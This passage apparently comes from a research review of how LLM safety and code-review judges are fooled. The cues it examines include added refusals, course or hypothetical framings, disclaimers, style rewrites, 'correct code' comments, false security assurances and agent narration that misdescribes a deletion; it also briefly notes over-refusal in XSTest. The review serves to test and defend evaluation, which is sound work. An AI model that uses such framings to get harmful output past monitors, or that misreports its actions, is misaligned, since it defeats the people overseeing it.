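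If judges have different biases, a vote between several of them might cancel some out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels that each decided by majority. One contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller models. They picked the third by hand, choosing Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because those two agreed well with the annotators and had opposite position biases. This third panel was the most robust, and its agreement with the annotators (70%) was close to that of the best single judge.

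The hand-picked panel still favoured apologies, probably because two of its three members, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, both preferred them. A majority vote can cancel only biases that its members do not share, such as these two models' preferences for opposite positions. The team also chose the members by their results on the same data that it then used to test the panel, so the improvement may be smaller on new replies.

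### Refusals and disclaimers on harmful replies

Many safety tests require a judge to label replies one at a time, and a pairwise test cannot show whether added words make such a judge label a harmful reply as safe. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 published replies from *JailbreakBench*. In 300 of them a chatbot had complied with a harmful request, and in the other 300 it had refused. The team wrote six texts to make the harmful replies sound safe and three to make the refusals sound dangerous. They put each text before or after the reply and used a program to check that the reply itself did not change by a single byte.

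One of the eight judges is a keyword list. Five use general chat models: DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-4o-mini, which appears twice with different rubrics (sets of grading instructions). The other two, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, are moderation models, which developers train specifically to filter unsafe content. Llama Guard 4 received no rubric, but gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did.

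The flip rates below count only harmful replies that the judge had correctly labelled unsafe before the edit, so every flip is a new error. The last row gives each judge's noise floor.

| Text added to a harmful reply | GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
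| Token refusal, then a hypothetical framing | 19.9% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Claim that the material is for a course | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Reflection on the ethics of the request | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Disclaimer at the start | 2.8% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Imitation of safety reasoning | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
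| Moral warning at the end | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Noise floor* | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Most of these numbers are close to zero, and the large ones all come from GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. The token refusal flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts (20%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 24%), but less than half that share of Llama Guard 4's. The course framing flipped 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct verdicts and hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. None of the added wording changed gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts by more than that judge's own noise. A purpose-built moderation model can therefore be robust, but Llama Guard 4's results show that not all of them are.

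Zhou and colleagues measured most of the noise floors by running each judge three times on the unedited replies and taking the share of replies that did not get the same verdict every time. With safe-or-unsafe verdicts, the chance that two single runs differ is two-thirds of that share. This lowers DeepSeek-Chat's noise floor from 4.8% to 3.2%, but its highest flip rate, 3.5%, is still too close to the floor to show an effect.

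Random variation does not explain the large flip rates either. The team also ran the judges three times on the edited replies and took the majority verdict, and the token refusal still flipped 18.2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. The refusal also made this judge less consistent, with its three verdicts disagreeing on 10% of the edited replies, compared with 0.5% of the originals. Llama Guard 4's verdicts hardly varied between runs. With the course framing, it passed 11.9% of the harmful replies on all three runs, so repeating the query would not correct these errors.

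Some added texts made judges stricter. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 10 harmful replies it had originally missed once they began with a disclaimer, and no verdict changed from harmful to safe. The moral warning had the same effect on Llama Guard 4 for 16 replies. The judge could have learned to associate warnings with harm, because chatbots seldom warn readers about harmless information. It could also have relied on what the warning states, which is that the information is dangerous.

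On the refusals, no added text flipped more than 2.3% of any LLM judge's correct verdicts. The keyword list changed its verdict on all 287 refusals it had judged correctly when a sentence was added saying that the requested information would follow. Adding the token refusal did not change the list's verdict on any harmful reply, although the list is supposed to look for such phrases, so its results are hard to interpret.

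A similar failure has occurred without anyone deliberately adding text. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes one case in which a Telugu prompt asked how to run a deepfake advertisement featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model gave a step-by-step procedure and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge found the reply acceptable and cited the ethics section as its reason.

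### Which harmful replies got through

How often the token refusal flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the reply's topic and the model that wrote it. It flipped the verdict on 46% of the replies about disinformation, 44% of those with sexual content and 29% of those about physical harm, but only 5% of those about government decision-making. It also flipped a much larger share of verdicts on replies from two older open-weight models (39% for Vicuna-13B and 26% for Llama 2 7B) than on replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (8% each). Llama Guard 4's errors under the course framing were spread evenly across the four models but concentrated in privacy (35%) and disinformation (33%).

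Neither judge flipped on any reply about malware or hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that code-like content is harder to disguise with a framing sentence than prose is. If so, judges of technical records may be harder to mislead this way, but the samples are tiny. GPT-4o-mini had 17 such replies. If its flip rate on them had matched its overall rate, the chance of no flips would have been about 2%, so its robustness on these replies may be real. Llama Guard 4 had 15 such replies and a lower overall flip rate, which makes the chance about 14%, so its lack of flips could easily be luck.

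The course framing is the closest of the nine texts to security vocabulary because it also mentions cybersecurity and an authorised exercise. It combines those words with a claim about the purpose of the material, and the team did not test the words and the claim separately. The token refusal also combines a refusal with a hypothetical framing, and either could have caused the flips. Tests of technical vocabulary in code and agent records need to separate such elements.

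This pattern may arise because wording matters most when the harm is less explicit. Disinformation can look like ordinary prose, and about 60% of the replies in this dataset break off mid-sentence because the original researchers had limited their length. Zhou and colleagues did not rate how explicit each reply was, so this explanation is a guess.

### Does an added refusal change the reply?

One objection to both experiments is that opening a reply with a refusal changes what the reply asserts. The refusal tells the user that the request is unacceptable, even if the reply then complies. A judge that changes its verdict may therefore be responding to the meaning of the message, in which case "surface cue" is the wrong name for what changed.

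Whether this is right depends on the judge's criterion. Zhou and colleagues told most of their judges to decide whether the reply contained useful content that advanced the harmful request. Their general rubric also classed a reply as unsafe if it opened with a refusal and then supplied the details. Under that criterion, the added refusal is irrelevant by definition. *SORRY-Bench* has the same rule. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) calls such a reply "safety-washed compliance" and instructs its judge, Claude Opus 4.7, to count it as compliance.

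Two annotators checked 145 items, including 100 on which at least one judge had flipped. They found the original content intact in every item and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90 of the 100 flips. The other 10 were replies that the dataset labelled as refusals but that contained harmful content, so the labels were wrong. The annotators therefore confirmed all 44 flips in which a judge had accepted a harmful reply. The check is limited because one annotator was an author, the other came from the same laboratory and saw only 40 items, and about half of the flips came from the keyword list.

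The objection has more force against the tie-detection test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked only which reply was safer, without defining the word. A judge could reasonably rate a harmful answer with a refusal attached as slightly safer than the same answer without one, because the refusal signals disapproval. That would justify GPT-4 Turbo's +97 but make Command R's −49 badly wrong. The judges read the same replies with the same instructions, so they cannot all be right.

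Zhou and colleagues also avoid the problem by reporting two groups of added text separately. Five of their nine texts change only the reply's tone, by adding a comment such as a disclaimer or a moral warning. The other four add a new claim, such as the token refusal or the course framing. The tone-only texts flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, and 0.6% or less for the other LLM judges. The texts that added a claim flipped 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4.

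The part of the effect that a change in meaning cannot explain is small. It exceeds the noise of the two vulnerable judges, but the evidence for a shift towards "safe" is weaker. The strongest tone-only text for GPT-4o-mini, the ethical reflection, moved 14 verdicts to "safe" and 5 to "unsafe". Given the number of comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues call these results suggestive.

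### The same judge with different instructions

GPT-4o-mini's two columns show how much the results can depend on the prompt, since only the rubric differed between them. The general rubric included separate questions about whether the reply refused and whether it supplied useful harmful content, an instruction to assess content instead of tone, and a warning about refusals followed by details. The other rubric, modelled on the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT, was shorter. Its instructions were to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content.

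With the shorter rubric, the flip rate for the token refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%, and the ethical reflection and the disclaimer no longer flipped any verdicts. The shorter rubric did slightly worse with a lecture about danger after a refusal, which flipped 2.3% of correct verdicts, up from 0.4%.

The general rubric had already warned against the exact trick that worked, so warning a judge about a cue is evidently not always enough to make it ignore the cue. The shorter rubric uses firmer wording ("ignore"), defines harm more narrowly and contains less text, but the experiment does not show which of these differences mattered. Finding out would require a series of rubrics that differ in one respect at a time. Nobody has shown that the shorter rubric would help Llama Guard 4, which was given no rubric, or a judge that assesses agents.

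### Rewriting the whole reply

Adding a sentence to a reply leaves the original content intact, but real replies differ in style throughout. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies from the *JailbreakBench* comparison set, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news and stories. A human annotator then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases.

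All four judges in this test were trained specifically to detect harmful content. The story style increased errors the most. The share of harmful replies that HarmBench's classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. ShieldGemma's rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies but wrongly flagged a few more harmless ones. The news style raised HarmBench's miss rate to 24% and hardly affected the others, while bullet points slightly improved accuracy for all four.

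The test used only 50 harmful replies, so the largest increase amounts to 12 replies and WildGuard's to 5. The rewriting could also have blurred some harmful details without changing the human label. Stories are not safety wording, but the test shows that style can hide harm from a judge without any apology, disclaimer or claim of good intentions. A judge that passes a test with apologies may therefore still be vulnerable to other changes in form.

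Feuer and colleagues examined more broadly how much safety counts in a judge's overall preference. They had judges compare answers to general user questions from the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark on five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and then pick an overall winner. They then correlated the answering models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Across four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style and 0.73 for safety.

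This finding supports less than the paper's title suggests. Few general questions invite harmful answers, so most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, which could do little to separate winners from losers. The judge also produced the style scores itself, so a good overall impression could have raised the style scores, rather than good style improving the overall impression. Finally, the judges were choosing the better answer and had not been told to prefer the safer one.

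A second experiment by the same team, which edited one strong model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again, gives firmer evidence about style. Making the tone sarcastic cut the model's score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each answer cut it by 13%. The team did not add anything unsafe, so the experiment cannot show how the judge would have weighed style against harm. But the results suggest that a general quality score is a poor substitute for a separate safety verdict.

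### Why the results differ

GPT-4o-mini took part in both experiments with added sentences, which makes it possible to compare the tasks without changing the model.

| Task for GPT-4o-mini | Added text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the safer of two otherwise identical replies | Apology | Net preference of +76 |
| Choose the safer of two chatbots' replies | Apology | Win rate up by 12 points |
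| Label a harmful reply with the general rubric | Token refusal and hypothetical framing | 19.9% of correct verdicts flip |
| Label a harmful reply with the content-only rubric | Token refusal and hypothetical framing | 1.7% of correct verdicts flip |

These results use different units and different replies, so their sizes are not directly comparable. They still show that no single number describes a judge's sensitivity. A cue can change a verdict more easily when two replies are nearly tied than when a reply is clearly harmful. The pairwise test is therefore good at detecting a bias, while the labelling test gives a better idea of how many harmful replies a judge would miss.

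A judge's prompt affects its accuracy even when no text is added to the replies. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran five published judging methods on the same underlying model and compared them, along with HarmBench's separately trained classifier, with human labels. On 330 replies that were not outright refusals, the method from *JailbreakBench*, which asks for one overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time. StrongREJECT's rubric was right 93.0% of the time, and JADES, which splits the harmful request into smaller questions and checks the reply against each, was right 95.2% of the time. Calling every reply a failed jailbreak would have been right 78% of the time, so JADES improved on that baseline by more than twice as much as the *JailbreakBench* method did. Mu did not test added sentences, so it is unknown whether the more accurate methods are also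 harder to mislead.

Judge models still differ when the task and prompt are the same. With the general rubric and the same token refusal, the flip rate was 19.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges also disagreed about the unedited replies. All eight, including the keyword list, gave the same verdict on only 55.5% of them, and they did not agree on which of the four chatbots was safest. The added texts also changed some judges' rankings of the chatbots, but the chatbots' scores were so close that Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the changes from chance.

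Claude 3 Haiku had a net preference for apologies of +67 in the earlier experiment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely reacted to a refusal in the later one. This does not establish that newer judges have solved the problem, because GPT-4o-mini's results show that the change of task alone could account for much of the difference. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests general-purpose judges for 12 kinds of bias, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, was still highly susceptible to several of them. Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-sized chat models to save money, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models available in 2026. Running the tie-detection test on current models would show whether the preference for apologies has gone or is just harder to detect with labelling tests.

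## Security vocabulary in code, documents and agent records

A second literature search also found no direct test of security vocabulary with a judge told to prefer the safer behaviour. The closest studies either use a different criterion, such as whether code is correct, or add a claim about safety instead of just a word.

At least one team has tried to guard against the problem. *CIPHER* (2026) uses a judge to find weaknesses in Python cryptography code, and the prompt warns the judge against "security-sounding variable names" such as "secure_key". It also tells the judge to ignore comments and to cite the lines that contain each weakness. The designers evidently thought such names might mislead a judge, but the warning doesn't show whether they do. It may also offer little protection, as GPT-4o-mini's errors with the token refusal showed.

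### Technical terms in ordinary answers

Security vocabulary is a kind of jargon, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models prefer answers with more jargon. For each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4o rewrote an answer with more technical terms, then rewrote the result in plainer language. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that the general effects of rewriting would not count as effects of jargon. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

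Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. Four reward models, which score replies to train other models, chose the answer with more jargon much more often than people did. On average, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also disagreed with people, but mostly about length and vagueness, so the strong result for jargon applies to the reward models.

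Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of replies from the reward models' public training data to see whether the models could have learned a preference for jargon from it. Where only one reply contained jargon, annotators had preferred that reply 54.4% of the time, a margin too small to justify a strong preference. The team suggests that training can amplify small imbalances like this one, but the comparison alone does not prove that the imbalance caused the models' preference.

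The study differs from a safety test because its criterion was general quality. The rewriting could also change the content. For example, the technical version of the exercise answer says that exercise breaks down fat, but the plain version doesn't mention this.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, worry that a judge of telecoms advice could favour answers full of jargon. They did not test jargon separately, but tested related features, such as extra length and appeals to authority, on six judges including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the edited answers scored lower than the originals. An irrelevant or incorrect reference to an authority cut GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94 out of 10, while extra length cut it only to 8.78. However, the team had chosen originals that GPT-4o already rated very highly,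 which left little room for an edit to raise the score, so the design was much better at detecting a penalty than a preference.

### Comments and names in code

Code is useful for testing surface cues because a programmer can change a comment or a variable name without changing what the program does. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) asked eight models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, to find security flaws in 228 code scenarios in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. Changing the names of functions or variables led to wrong answers in 26% of cases, and adding library functions did so in 17%. These models are now old, and a wrong answer can be either a missed flaw or a false alarm.

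Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured the direction of the effect. They collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. After removing all comments, they inserted the comment "correct code" at the top of each solution and asked six judges whether the solution was correct. These are the Python results for three of the judges.

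| Judge | Correct programs accepted, no comment | Correct programs accepted, with comment | Incorrect programs rejected, no comment | Incorrect programs rejected, with comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 63.1% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 63.5% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 65.3% |

The comment made all three judges more likely to accept a program, whether or not it worked. Comments implying that an expert had written the code had much less effect. In C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, they changed the rejection rate for incorrect programs by at most 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

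A comment that states the desired verdict therefore had a larger effect on the judges than one that only praises the author. The judges may respond to words the comment shares with the criterion, or they may accept its claim as true. Either explanation suggests that a comment such as "secure code" might help a program pass a security review, but Moon and colleagues tested only correctness.

Their results for variable names complicate any test of a name like "secure_key". Replacing the original names with random 24-letter strings made the three judges in the table reject fewer incorrect programs, by 2.1 to 12.6 points in the same four languages. The strings have no meaning, so the judges cannot have been responding to a claim. Longer strings had larger effects. If a judge prefers "secure_key" to "key", it may just be because the name is longer. A comparison with "second_key", which has the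 same number of characters, would be fairer.

Evidence suggests that comments have little effect on security reviews. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 code samples with various comments, including false statements that a security team had audited the code. None of the differences in detection was statistically significant, though a test with 100 samples could miss a small effect.

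Thornton tested newer models than most of those Moon and colleagues used, and the task and comments were also different, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. The choice of model does matter. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI tools for code, tested six LLMs on finding vulnerabilities in superficially altered code. Their robustness varied widely and was largely unrelated to their accuracy on the unaltered code.

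### Telling a reviewer that the code is secure

Code reviewers usually also see context, which may include who wrote the code, what the author says about the change, and the results of earlier checks. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such context by giving six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Some prompts were neutral, and others included a claim that the code did not contain a specific type of vulnerability. The table shows how many files each model flagged as vulnerable.

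| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Fixed files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged, "secure" prompt | Fixed files flagged, "secure" prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
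| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97% to 4% when the model was told that the code was secure. It lost little ability to tell fixed files from unfixed ones, because with the neutral prompt it had flagged nearly every file. The assertion mainly changed how willing the models were to flag anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated the two groups better with the assertion, flagging them at rates that differed by 21 points instead of 2. Part of this improvement is an artefact, because two rates close to 100% cannot differ by much.

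High detection rates with the neutral prompt also overstate what the models understood. Alexopoulos and colleagues read the explanations for correct detections and found that between 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of them identified the wrong problem.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found a similar pattern with eight models and 435 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions. In one test, they told the models that an automated analysis had marked the function either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 28 percentage points lower with the "SAFE" label than with the "VULNERABLE" label, but its false-alarm rate was also 32 points lower. Llama 3.3's detection rate was 41 points lower with the "SAFE" label, while GPT-5.2's was 9 points higher.

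A reliable scanner's result is good evidence, especially for a model that can hardly tell vulnerable code from fixed code, so an earlier verdict isn't necessarily a surface cue. The author's reputation is less direct evidence about the code. In another test, the prompt attributed the function either to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's well-known team of vulnerability researchers, or to a newly hired junior developer. The five open-weight models' detection rate was 18 points lower, on average, when the function was attributed to the security engineer.

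As a control, Shahriar and colleagues also compared a long-time contributor known for making code faster with a newcomer whose earlier work had been inefficient. Neither description mentioned security, yet the average difference was larger, at 24 points. General reputation, rather than the word "security", could therefore explain both results. A test of "encrypted" needs a similar control, such as a favourable technical word unrelated to security.

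Attributing code to a security engineer rather than a junior developer had little overall effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twelve vulnerabilities passed as safe only when the engineer was the author, and 15 passed only when the junior developer was. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two biases that cancel out. The differences could also be noise, because these 27 flips are only 6% of the vulnerable functions, and some judges change that many verdicts when given identical input twice.

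Authorship also changed detection by an average of 17 points for vulnerabilities that require careful reasoning, such as division by zero, compared with about 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern. This fits the idea that judges rely more on context when the evidence in the text is hard to interpret.

### False assurances about a single check

Telling a model that code is secure adds both a claim and favourable words, and either could cause the effect. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, isolate the claim more carefully. They built a program that analyses C and C++ code and writes notes on potentially dangerous operations, such as reading from a list at a position that an outsider can influence. Each note lists which checks protect the operation and which are missing. They then gave models the same function with either true or false notes about the same operations.

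A false assurance is a note that describes a missing check as present. One such note describes line 12 as ensuring that a number is not negative, but the line only returns an error value. A false alarm is a note that describes an existing check as missing or as failing to protect the operation. A model can refute either kind by reading the function.

False assurances cut the accuracy of DeepSeek's deepseek-chat on vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. False alarms were meant to lower its accuracy on fixed functions but raised it from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao attribute this to the alarm drawing the model's attention to the operation, where it finds the check. In their written answers, the models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, which supports this explanation. Finding a check that exists is also probably easier than confirming that one is missing.

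Some models flag almost every function, which leaves a false alarm little room to make them flag more. Comparing accuracy alone can then be misleading, so Liu and Gao measure how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

Δ_assurance = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ_alarm = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

A = Δ_assurance − Δ_alarm

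The first line applies to vulnerable functions and the second to fixed ones. The asymmetry A is positive when assurances are more persuasive than alarms. For deepseek-chat, Δ_assurance is about 0.11 and Δ_alarm about −0.12, so A is about 0.23. A general change in how often the model flags code would shift both kinds of verdict by similar amounts and leave A near zero.

Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven models they had not used before, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and false assurances lowered the detection rates of four of the seven by 13 to 19 points. A model's general tendency to flag code still limits how far each kind of note can move its verdicts, so the measure does not remove the problem entirely.

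This result seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that unfavourable cues lowered quality scores more than favourable ones raised them. However, the two experiments differ in what the judge could verify. If a note says a check is missing, a model can look for that check, but it cannot tell from an answer alone whether 87% of reviewers disliked the answer.

The true and false notes in Liu and Gao's experiment have much the same technical style and differ mainly in what they claim, whereas a vocabulary test would keep the claims the same and change the words. The results are good evidence that models accept false assurances about security, but they don't show whether a word like "hardened" would have any effect if it made no false claim.

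### Query words in documents

Research on search engines comes closer to separating the effect of a word from the effect of its meaning. In the tests described earlier, inserting a query's words into irrelevant passages made many models more likely to label those passages relevant.

Ordinary validation did not reveal this weakness. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* found that some of the models it tested agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. However, the models called passages relevant more often than people did, so their "not relevant" labels were more trustworthy than their "relevant" labels.

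If safety judges made the same kind of error, a "safe" verdict on a text full of safety words would deserve more suspicion than an "unsafe" one. The analogy is strongest for the word "safe", because these experiments inserted the query's own words and "safe" appears in the criterion. It is weaker for "encrypted" and "authenticated", which are only related terms.

### Alarming words in harmless text

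The reverse error is to treat harmless text as unsafe because it contains a word such as "kill" or "attack". *XSTest* provides the best-known evidence, but it tested chat models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, rather than judges. The paper attributes the unnecessary refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model responds to particular words and misses their meaning in context. It suggests that "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training. GPT-4 made far fewer such errors, although it refused to give email addresses for public bodies such as Britain's National Health Service.

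A model that refuses too readily isn't necessarily a poor judge, because answering a request and assessing a reply are different tasks. Chao and colleagues compared judges on the second task, drawing partly on *XSTest*, but they did not include versions of the same replies without the alarming words, so we cannot tell from their comparison how many of GPT-4's false alarms those words caused.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares two cost models, which are classifiers trained to score how unsafe a reply is. It reports that the newer model does not penalise harmless replies just because they contain words such as "hacking". For three replies that people had labelled safe, the older model gave scores between 0.68 and 0.80, and the newer one between 0.005 and 0.36. A few printed examples are weak evidence, and neither model is a prompted judge.

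The code experiments cover prompted models. When Shahriar and colleagues replaced the label "SAFE" with "VULNERABLE", the false-alarm rate and detection rate moved in the same direction for all eight models, and both rose for six of them. However, the label makes a claim about the code, so the experiment does not test an alarming word used harmlessly.

Such a test would be especially useful for security work, where honest reports contain alarming words. A judge that reacts to the word "attack" could mark down an agent that truthfully writes "I blocked an injection attack". If the judge reacts to "blocked" instead, it could approve of an agent that blocked nothing.

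### An agent's actions and its account of them

An agent's record can contain both an action log and a narration. The log lists the commands the agent ran, with their exact settings, and what the system returned. The narration is the agent's own account, such as its reasoning before a step or its summary at the end. Suppose a log shows that an agent sent a command to delete the folder "backups" and that the system confirmed the deletion. The narration might read "I securely removed outdated files over an authenticated connection". Only the log shows what the agent deleted, so a judge should check the narration against it.

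*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how judges decide whether web agents have completed their tasks. It found that changing an agent's stated reasoning can change the verdict even when the agent's actions and the system's responses stay the same. Because the judges assessed task success rather than safety, the size of the effect on safety verdicts is unknown.

Agent logs also contain suggestive wording, because people choose the names of tools, folders and settings. A tool called "secure_cleanup" may delete files just as destructively as one called "cleanup". The results for variable names in code are relevant to this problem, although nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with tool names in agent records.

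Judges also make many errors on agent records that no one has altered. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* tested five judges on 5,219 records from four collections. JEV answers fixed questions with probabilities, while the other four are LLMs that also write explanations. Each judge scored the risk from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as "unsafe". The first two columns of figures are averages over the four collections, excluding records without a valid verdict.

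| Judge | Detection rate | Share of "unsafe" verdicts that were correct | Records with a valid verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEV | 79.2% | 77.1% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | 51.6% | 99.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 91.9% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.4% | 93.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 37.2% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

Three of the judges were nearly always right when they called a record unsafe, but they missed between 36% and 63% of the unsafe records. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed fewer, but almost half of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. Missing verdicts can also make a judge look better than it is. On one collection, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 98.7% of the time, but it returned a valid verdict on only 151 of the 500 records.

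Detection rates varied widely with the type of record. GLM-5.2 detected 88.2% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a collection of mostly short interactions, but only 31.2% in MCPHunt, where the danger is that an agent passes data such as passwords between services that should be separate. MCPHunt's records are also much longer, so either the length or the kind of risk could explain the difference. The team revised the labels in two collections itself, including MCPHunt, which adds some uncertainty.

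The study did not vary the wording of the records, so its results don't show how many of these errors came from security vocabulary. But the errors do affect how researchers should test for its influence. Qwen3-Next-80B detected only 13.8% of the unsafe records in MCPHunt. Adding "encrypted" to the records it missed could not flip their verdicts to "safe", because the judge had already called them safe. A flip rate calculated over all unsafe records would therefore be low even if the word flipped most of the verdicts on the records the judge had detected.

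## How far the wording of the instruction governs the verdict

A judge's verdict depends on the criterion it applies as well as the text it assesses. A tester who writes "prefer the safer behaviour" probably assumes the judge will follow that instruction, but the judge may instead apply an idea of safety learned in training. The evidence on whether judges follow such instructions is mixed. They usually become stricter or more lenient when told to, but they rarely adopt a new definition of what is unsafe. Some also change their verdicts when the instruction is reworded but keeps the same meaning.

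### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for the same task and gave them all to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge assessed six chat models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. All 12 prompts defined a harmful reply the same way, as one that gives specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour in the request.

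Zhang varied the structure and framing of the prompts. In the atomic prompts, Zhang told the judge to split the reply into separate claims and to call it harmful if any claim gave dangerous information. In the holistic prompts, Zhang told the judge to give one overall assessment. The identity prompts described the judge as an expert, such as "a senior AI safety evaluator", while the neutral prompts described only the task. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

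The harmful-response rate, the share of replies the judge labelled harmful, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across prompts for DeepSeek V3, a swing of 24.2 percentage points. The average swing for the six models was 13.4 points. The prompts' structure and framing accounted for little of this variation. Holistic prompts gave rates about 3 points higher than atomic ones, and neutral prompts 1.5 points higher than identity ones. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or framing moved DeepSeek V3's rate by as much as 20.1 points.

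When one neutral holistic prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", the judge called 20.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful. When another began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric", it called 37.5% harmful. A reader would struggle to guess from these sentences which prompt would make the judge stricter.

Most of the variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted material. The rate for these requests changed by 39.6 points, while no other category changed by more than 5.4 points and harassment did not change at all. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average rate across the six models changed. The shared definition fits copyright badly, because a reply that reproduces a protected text hardly provides "actionable information".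 The wording of the prompt therefore mattered most where the definition left the verdict unclear.

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the prompts produce different verdicts but not which prompt is right. Zhang also did not measure the judge's noise floor, but noise is unlikely to explain the main result because the third version of each prompt gave the highest rate for nearly every model.

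### Paraphrases and real changes of policy

Changing what a safety policy means can change the correct verdict on the same item, so a judge should respond to such changes. A paraphrase leaves the correct verdict the same. If the judge's verdict changes anyway, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

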